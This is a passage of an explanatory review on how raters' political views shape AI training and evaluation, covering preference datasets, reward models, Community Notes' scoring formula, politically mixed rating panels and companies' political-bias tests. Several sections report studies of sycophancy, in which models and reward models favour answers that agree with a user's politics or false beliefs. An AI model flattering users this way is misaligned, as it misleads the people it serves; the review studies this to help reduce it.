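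Sharma and colleagues also tested a separate group of raters on 266 misconceptions. For each misconception, the researchers generated one answer that corrected it and one that convincingly endorsed it. Five crowdworkers without internet access chose between each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Raters can therefore reward a falsehood simply because they can't tell it is false, and leniency toward answers whose politics they share would add to these errors.

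Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's false belief above a correction. For each prompt in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement with the false belief rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as their theory predicts. The questions came from general knowledge tests, so the result does not show how often reward models score political falsehoods above corrections.

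The newest evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than many researchers have assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to assess whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time; the other comparisons were ties. The figures were 28.4% and 19.8% in votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, and 15.8% and 14.3% in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

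Much of this preference was also appropriate, because raters favoured agreement when the user's factual claim was right. The three datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and how they are asked.

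A small average preference for agreement doesn't rule out a political effect, because partisan preferences can cancel out. If a user makes a false claim that suits Republicans, Republican raters may prefer the answer that agrees, while Democratic raters prefer the one that objects. Pooled, the raters would seem to have no preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't divide raters by politics, so their analysis can't detect this.

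Users may be no better at penalising errors when they give feedback. Naveed and Fain also tested two versions of their chatbot designed to be sycophantic. On the factual test described earlier, the more extreme version was right only 8.7% of the time, while the ordinary version was right 60% of the time. Participants who discussed policy with them did not rate the two versions significantly differently on trust, respect or satisfaction. The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a moderate difference, but a developer relying on these ratings would have had little reason to reject the worse version.

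### Political sycophancy

*Political sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to tell users what suits their politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) measured it in six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the models the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most, and compared their answers with those of each party's supporters.

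When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions, depending on the model. When the researchers began the prompt by saying that the asker was a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14% and 43%. When they said the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%. Their main measure was the distance between the models' answers and the public's, and on that measure the shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left.

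The models' answers already leaned left, so they had little room to move further in that direction. The imbalance therefore doesn't mean that the models adapt more readily to Republicans. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking would want to hear. Even when the prompt didn't state that person's identity, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The researchers suggest that the usual left lean comes partly from tailoring answers to an assumed questioner, whom the models typically described as a researcher or pollster. They caution that a model's explanation may not reflect how it arrives at an answer.

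A user's politics can reach the model through a label or a stated opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave 13 models news items about policy dilemmas, along with a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Some models moved more in response to the label and others to the opinion. The combined effect was generally smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Giving some models a political persona of their own changed their starting positions but had little effect on how far the user could move them, so telling a model to hold a particular position is unlikely to cure sycophancy.

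These studies measured opinions, so a model's answers could have shifted a lot without containing a factual error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded whether claims were valid and found evidence that a user's profile can also affect mistakes. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Their questions covered many subjects besides politics.

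*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) attributes sycophancy to raters' preference for agreeable answers during training. That is probably only part of the cause. Sharma and colleagues tracked Anthropic's Claude 2 through reinforcement learning and found that some forms of sycophancy increased, but that the model was already sycophantic at the start. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, were more sycophantic on political questions. Tests on finished models can't separate these causes.

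Political sycophancy also makes users miss a larger share of errors, because more of the errors agree with their politics and users are more likely to miss those. The effect is modest. At the rates implied by the pooled headline experiments, users would miss about 27 of 100 errors if half agreed with their politics, and 30 if 80 did. At the rates implied by Hubeny and colleagues' results, they would miss about 28 and 34. A system that makes more errors to please its users would do more harm than one that only changes the slant of its errors.

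### Approval of one-sided and balanced answers

Stray and colleagues' dataset, PARETO, shows that training on ratings need not produce one-sided answers, even if raters' politics strongly affect those ratings. The researchers took 200 prompts on 20 issues, nearly all from Reddit posts, and collected eight answers to each, for a total of 1,600. Five were ordinary answers from different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, two that argued for opposite sides and one that gave each side a short paragraph. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

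| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gives both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People liked answers from their own side much more than answers from the other side. On average, they approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers from their own side, but the gap was larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the issue did not have two sides.

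A moderately lopsided pool of raters could still favour balanced answers. If a developer chose between these three kinds of answer by average approval, and 70% of raters were liberal, the balanced answer would score 0.69 and the liberal one 0.67. The liberal answer would win only if more than about 78% of raters were liberal, and the same threshold applies to the conservative answer with conservative raters. This is only a rough guide to training, because participants rated single answers instead of choosing between pairs.

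The result also concerns slant rather than errors. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values, such as whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, and did not ask participants whether the answers were accurate. They acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth, but expect that requiring approval from both sides would make answers more accurate, because people would object to misleading arguments from their opponents. The evidence on headlines supports this for errors that favour one side, but errors that neither side has reason to dislike would not get this scrutiny.

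Asking raters about accuracy might not solve the problem. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether they approved of an answer and whether it was fair, was biased against their view, included their view and summarised the issue well. Answers to all five questions were correlated, though less closely for the question about bias, which was worded in the opposite direction. The researchers cite similar findings about news, where readers' ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness mostly reflect a single overall impression. A rater who dislikes an answer may therefore also rate it as inaccurate.

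The wording of the rating question still matters somewhat. Raters scored balanced answers at most about 2% lower on fairness than answers that took their side, a smaller drop than for approval. People seem able to call an answer fair even when they would have preferred one that agreed with them.

### How raters' politics reach the model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether political differences in ratings carry over to models trained on them. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the answers as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group. The copies trained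 on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings.

Raters' politics can affect what a model learns, even when everyone rates the same material. Ratings of emotional awareness differed by political orientation, but ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and stereotyping did not differ significantly. Emotional awareness is partly a matter of taste, and none of the five rating questions concerned factual accuracy, so the difference doesn't show that either group missed more errors.

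In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that training a reward model on questions with known answers, which is one way to keep raters' politics out of training, may not make the model politically neutral. They first tested three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary preference ratings. The test used 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

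Partisan raters could have caused that, so the researchers trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts: general knowledge questions that often attract false answers, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by AI. They trained three sizes of model on each set, and 11 of the 12 combinations favoured the left-leaning statements. The lean was usually stronger in larger models.

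The lean appeared even after the researchers removed political content from the training facts. They had found such content in about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others. They also considered style, because if false and right-leaning statements both happened to contain more words such as "not", a reward model might learn to mark them down. A simple model that used only short sequences of words showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts but not on the other three sets, so style explains little of the result.

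That leaves the cause open. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned which issues are politically charged from the text used in their earlier training. The lean varied by topic, with the reward models preferring left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labour unions but right-leaning ones on taxes. Perhaps some of the climate statements rest on better-supported facts, in which case a higher score would not be a fault. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made one side's statements more convincing. Even the largest of the newly trained models was also small by today's standards.

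The study shows that a politically slanted reward model does not prove that raters were partisan, because the same lean can appear when every comparison is scored with an answer key. Showing that raters' leniency contributed would require information about the raters.

### The missing data on politics and accuracy

No public preference dataset appears to record both the politics of the raters and the factual accuracy of the answers. PARETO includes raters' positions on each issue, and Ali and colleagues' data include political orientation, but neither includes a measure of accuracy. Stray and colleagues considered two other large datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, for their own work and found neither suitable. Community Alignment has no political prompts. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so different people did not rate the same answers, and the data do not include their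 positions on the issues.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared how people of different ideologies labelled social media posts about a US election. Ideology had an association of 0.27 with how often they called a post speculation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Party had a much weaker association with the label "conspiracy", at 0.07. These labels involve some judgment about evidence, but a speculative post can turn out to be true, so they don't measure misses or false alarms.

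A direct test could be fairly small. Researchers could adapt the planted-error experiment on the deficit by showing raters the correct answer beside one of the false ones. If raters preferred the correct answer 85% of the time when the error went against their politics and 74% when it fit their politics, about 200 comparisons of each kind, each by a different person, would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers could also use ratings they already have, by asking the raters about their politics and checking a sample of the political answers for errors.

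## Politically mixed panels for rating and red-teaming AI

Mixing Democratic and Republican raters is an obvious remedy for partisan leniency, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers in advance. In the worked example on training, a pool with equal numbers from each party penalised an error by the same amount whichever party it helped. The best evidence on how well mixing works comes from fact-checking.

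### Balanced crowds and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article online. Separately, 1,128 ordinary Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles, spending about 36 seconds on each. Half of the participants saw only the headline and opening lines, and the other half also saw the outlet's name. The researchers then averaged the ratings within politically balanced groups of various sizes.

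The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, and at 0.56 for political articles. When laypeople saw which outlet published an article, the average rating of eight people correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and the average of 22 people at 0.66. When laypeople didn't see the outlet, 12 people were needed to reach 0.57. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small, politically balanced crowd can match professionals.

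The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than any one fact-checker's ratings. A fourth fact-checker whose ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of each of the others would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. Still, a crowd of 22 people who had done no research came close to that.

The crowd did well even though individual members often misjudged headlines. A group of 26 people who saw each article's outlet rated a true article above one that was not true 86% of the time (a d′ of about 1.5). The crowd was less accurate on articles where the fact-checkers disagreed.

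Political balance may have contributed little to the groups' agreement with the fact-checkers. Groups of 26 Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as balanced groups of 26 did, and all-Democrat groups needed only about half as many people as balanced ones to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. But a correlation across all the articles can hide leniency towards one side's falsehoods. If the fact-checkers leaned left, as many Republicans believe, measuring agreement with them would also overstate Democrats' accuracy. Balance is meant to stop a group's mistakes from favouring one party, and an overall accuracy score can't show whether it does.

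### Volunteers who choose what to check

Allen and colleagues assigned articles at random, so raters could not choose to criticize only the other party. Volunteers on Birdwatch, which Twitter launched in 2021, could instead write a note on any tweet they considered misleading and rate other people's notes.

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that volunteer fact-checkers on Twitter mostly fact-checked their political opponents' tweets. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. Democrats rated 83% of fellow Democrats' fact-checks as helpful, compared with 43% of Republicans'. Republicans rated 87% of fellow Republicans' fact-checks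 as helpful, compared with 26% of Democrats'.

Rand points out that this could still work, because each side would police the other. Professional fact-checkers looked at 57 of the tweets that volunteers had flagged as misleading, and at least one agreed with the volunteers in 86% of cases. Requiring only one to agree is a generous standard, since professionals often disagree. The figure also doesn't account for misleading tweets that no volunteer flagged. If few Republicans take part, for example, Democrats' false tweets may go unchallenged.

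### Scoring notes by approval across viewpoints

Birdwatch originally displayed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, so a large group with the same politics could push its own notes through. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which X, as Twitter is now called, still uses in expanded form under the name Community Notes. It predicts each rating as

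μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and they have the same sign if the two are on the same side. The software infers these viewpoints from who agrees with whom, rather than from stated party affiliation. i_n is the approval that leniency and viewpoint do not explain. X displays a note if i_n is at least 0.4, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

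Suppose 100 left-wing and 10 right-wing volunteers rate two notes. All are equally lenient (i_u = 0), the left-wing volunteers have a viewpoint of −1 and the right-wing volunteers +1, and μ is 0.3.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who approve | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right-wing raters who approve | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Overall approval | 88% | 80% |
| f_n | −0.375 | 0 |
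| i_n | 0.275 | 0.5 |

The old rule would have displayed only note A, while the new one displays only note B. In this simple case, i_n is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus μ, so a crowd with more raters from one side produces the same result as a balanced panel would.

The real system is stricter towards divisive notes. When fitting the formula, it penalises large values of i_n more heavily than large values of f_u and f_n, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoints where possible. It also requires f_n to be close enough to the middle.

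The formula doesn't use known correct answers, so i_n measures how widely people approve of a note and can't show whether it is true. A developer could score AI answers the same way, but would face the same limitation.

### Accuracy and coverage of Community Notes

In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared the eight months before the change of formula with the seven months after it. Contributors, including those who took part in both periods, became less clearly divided into two political camps. Contributors also rated one another's notes more negatively. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 notes and rated those from after the change as more helpful on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The change was not an experiment, so other developments on the platform could explain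 these results.

Bertani and colleagues cite early findings that notes can be about as accurate as professional fact-checks. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, cites evidence that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate on at least some subjects. People across the political spectrum generally trust such notes more than labels from outside fact-checkers, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026).

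Coverage is a bigger problem. Bertani and colleagues report that only about 13% of posts for which users have written a note ever display one, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 29,294 posts that X users had asked Grok to verify. Only 15.6% had a note, and 3.3% displayed one. Chatbots may be reducing coverage further, since He and colleagues cite research associating the launch of Grok's and Perplexity's fact-checking accounts with lower use of Community Notes.

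The system also does nothing about false alarms. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts true, among those on which it gave a clear verdict. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts that users had questioned, but X's rules don't let it display such notes. A panel that checks AI answers could avoid this problem by recording which disputed claims turned out to be correct.

In September 2022, X also began to reward contributors whose ratings matched a note's eventual status, a practice that an employer of raters might be tempted to copy. New contributors had to earn enough of these rewards before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the middle. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between shared viewpoint and a favourable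 rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Alimohammadi and colleagues believe that raters in the minority learned to predict the majority's verdict, though raters may instead have become fairer. They note that controversial topics also received relatively fewer notes. Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in October 2022 complicates both interpretations. If Alimohammadi and colleagues are right, paying a mixed panel to agree would gradually remove the disagreement that made it worth assembling. They propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent, including those who consistently disagree with the majority.

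### A mixed panel that deliberates

Crowds on Mechanical Turk and X vote without discussing anything first, whereas in Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 randomly selected voters spend four or five days on one ballot measure. They question campaigners from both sides and independent experts, then write a page for other voters with the main facts and the strongest accurate arguments for and against the measure.

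*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on 13 of these reviews in five states, with 10,872 voters in total. Some voters read the panel's page and others did not, and all judged whether claims about the measure were true. Reading the page raised the share of correct answers from 44% to about 54%. Democrats and Republicans learned about equally. Accuracy fell significantly on three of the 69 claims with enough data to test individually, but none of these declines remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

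A mixed panel can produce a factual summary that people in both parties learn from. The experiments measured what readers learned rather than how many errors the panel caught, and they included no one-sided panel for comparison. The experts and campaigners may have mattered more than the mix of voters. Like the judges in AI debates, panel members heard both sides, but they could also question specialists who weren't trying to win. Five days of deliberation is too slow for routine ratings, but a panel could use it to review a few disputed answers or the instructions that raters follow.

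### Rating needs a verdict and red-teaming needs a discovery

A developer needs a single score for each answer it uses in training, so it has to combine the raters' opinions. Averaging the two parties' ratings with equal weight prevents the larger party from deciding the score. Requiring approval from both parties goes further, because strong approval from one can't make up for objections from the other.

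Unlike rating, *red-teaming* is a deliberate search for faults, usually before release. If five testers see nothing wrong with an answer and the sixth shows that its deficit figure is a year out of date, the team has succeeded, even though averaging their opinions would hide the error.

Suppose six people independently check a chatbot's answer. Each has a 0.3 chance of spotting an error that suits their politics (a congruent error) and a 0.6 chance of spotting one that goes against their politics. When the answer is correct, each wrongly flags it with probability 0.1 if it is congruent and 0.3 if it isn't. As in the first worked example, d′ is about 0.8 in both cases and only the threshold differs.

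When the error fits the politics of all six members, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. With three members from each side, it is 1 − 0.7³ × 0.4³, or 98%. But the mixed panel also raises the chance that someone flags a correct answer, from 47% to 75%. The table also shows stricter rules for the mixed panel.

| Panel and rule | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
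|---|---|---|
| Six congruent members, any one flags | 88% | 47% |
| Three from each side, any one flags | 98% | 75% |
| Three from each side, at least one from each flags | 61% | 18% |
| Three from each side, any three flag | 56% | 9% |

The stricter rules are better for reaching a final verdict than for finding errors. Requiring a flag from each side would discard more than a third of the errors that the same six people had found.

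A panel of six Democrats would find 88% of the errors that favour Democrats and 99.6% of those that favour Republicans, an average of 94%. The mixed panel finds 98% of both, so it finds more errors overall as well as treating the parties equally. When an error favours Democrats, a sixth Democrat adds little to the first five, whereas a Republican would be twice as likely to spot it.

If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, the mixed panel flags about 49 of them, along with 712 true claims. Six members who share the politics of the claims would flag 44 false claims and 445 true ones. The mixed panel therefore finds about five more errors but raises 267 more false alarms. Someone has to check every flag against evidence, preferably without knowing the politics of the person who raised it, because the checker's own leniency could otherwise undo the benefit.

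The example also assumes that panel members miss errors independently of one another. If one error in five is too obscure for any of them to notice, the panel will find at most 80% of the errors, whatever its mix of parties.

### Who the raters and red-teamers are

Developers do not appear to publish the political makeup of their red teams, so outsiders can't tell whether any team resembles the mixed panel or the six Democrats. Outsiders know slightly more about annotators, the people who label text for AI training.

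Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, deliberately recruited politically diverse Americans but still ended up with more liberals than conservatives. One of their studies had 641 annotators, 59% liberal and 29% conservative, and the other had 173, 54% liberal and 30% conservative. If a developer drew panels of six at random from the first pool, about one in eight would have no conservatives, and about one in 200 would have no liberals. To be sure of a mixed panel, a developer has to reserve places for each political group.

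The annotators rated how offensive and how racist they found social media posts. Conservatives tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did (a correlation of −0.44), and were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Like the ratings of emotional awareness described earlier, these differences don't show that either group missed factual errors.

Raters' specific beliefs predicted their ratings better than their general politics did. Ratings of racism correlated at −0.57 with a scale of racist beliefs and at 0.53 with the belief that hate speech does harm. A panel could therefore have equal numbers of liberals and conservatives but little variety in the beliefs that affect its judgments.

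Community Notes has a similar problem. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted its formula to 212.9 million ratings, with two dimensions of disagreement instead of one. The first was left against right. The second was largely independent of the first, and they interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that were also uncontroversial on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that were most divisive on it.

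The result suggests that party is a crude measure of who will disagree, though some of the unpublished notes may just have been worse. A Democrat and a Republican who both distrust health agencies may miss the same false claim about a vaccine. For medical answers, a panel mixed by trust in institutions might find more errors than one mixed by party.

### How companies test for political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests in which AI models, rather than mixed panels of people, judge whether answers are politically biased. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. A model called GPT-5 thinking scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults:

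- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most. OpenAI also applied the same test to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias.

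These scores mainly concern slant and tone. None of the five checks factual accuracy, so an answer that calmly understated the deficit could pass. The 0.01% is also a share of all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers, since it was one of the models tested. A model that has learned to treat one side's vocabulary as neutral may overlook that vocabulary when grading.

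Anthropic used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade how even-handedly models responded to political requests. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 also graded responses to 250 of the prompts, as a check. The two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of responses even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A second grader can reveal such disagreements, but two models trained on similar text may share a slant that neither detects.

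Older models responded to political labels. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had four models from OpenAI and Meta classify 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos. They showed the models each statement with no party named and with each of four party names. Adding the Greens' name made the models 14 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made them 17 points more likely to call it negative. Human coders had responded only to the names of the two more extreme parties, while the models also responded to the centrist ones. Current models may behave differently, but removing clues to the author's politics before grading would be an easy precaution.

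Federal policy has made these tests more important commercially. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required government contractors' AI to be "ideologically neutral", and that companies have since tuned their models against tests of neutrality. They object that the companies disclose little about how their tests work, don't use human evaluations and don't rigorously define "neutral". A developer can therefore improve its score without knowing whether people in either party would notice the difference.

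Human ratings could provide that check. Andrew Hall's surveys found that members of both parties saw a left-wing slant in many models. In a Stanford GSB article, he suggests that companies measure users' perceptions and adjust their models accordingly. A company could do this inexpensively by having a politically mixed panel rate a few hundred answers that an AI grader had passed. If members of one party repeatedly objected to answers with high marks, the company would know which answers to review, but it would still have to work out whether the problem was with the answers or the panel.

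### When expertise matters more than balance

A person who knows the subject can find errors without raising so many false alarms. Suppose a budget specialist catches 90% of false claims about the deficit and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. In the same 1,000 claims, the specialist would find 45 of the 50 errors and raise about 48 false alarms. The mixed panel found four more errors but raised 712 false alarms.

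Real experts are not always that good, as disagreements between fact-checkers show, and they have political views too. But the laypeople in the study by Allen and colleagues succeeded partly because headlines can sound implausible. A wrong figure in a fluent answer may sound plausible, and six people who don't know the right figure can only guess, whichever parties they support.

Crowds don't entirely replace experts, because they draw on experts' work. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to professional fact-checkers in at least 5% of all English notes, in 7% of those rated helpful and in only 1% of those rated unhelpful. An AI developer could likewise have a mixed panel flag possible errors, then ask specialists to use evidence to determine whether the flags are right.

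### When both parties approve of a falsehood

Raters from both parties can approve of a false answer if the error favors neither party, or if they share a misconception. They can also approve of an answer because it leaves something out. *Community Notes* points out that scoring by cross-party approval does not correct bias by omission, since raters can judge only the notes that someone has written.

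The opposite mistake may be more common on divisive subjects. Suppose 90% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans approve of an answer that correctly puts the deficit at $1.99 trillion. With the same μ of 0.3, the answer's i_n is 0.3, below the 0.4 that Community Notes requires. If 75% of each party approved of a vaguer answer without the figure, it would score 0.45. A developer that trained a chatbot on these scores would teach it to avoid true statements that one party dislikes. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in 13 countries which found that Community Notes leaves too much polarising content uncorrected around elections.

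Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their equal-approval standard only to questions about values, but many answers also contain factual claims. A developer could first have someone check the deficit figure against Treasury data, then ask a mixed panel whether the rest of the answer treats both parties fairly.
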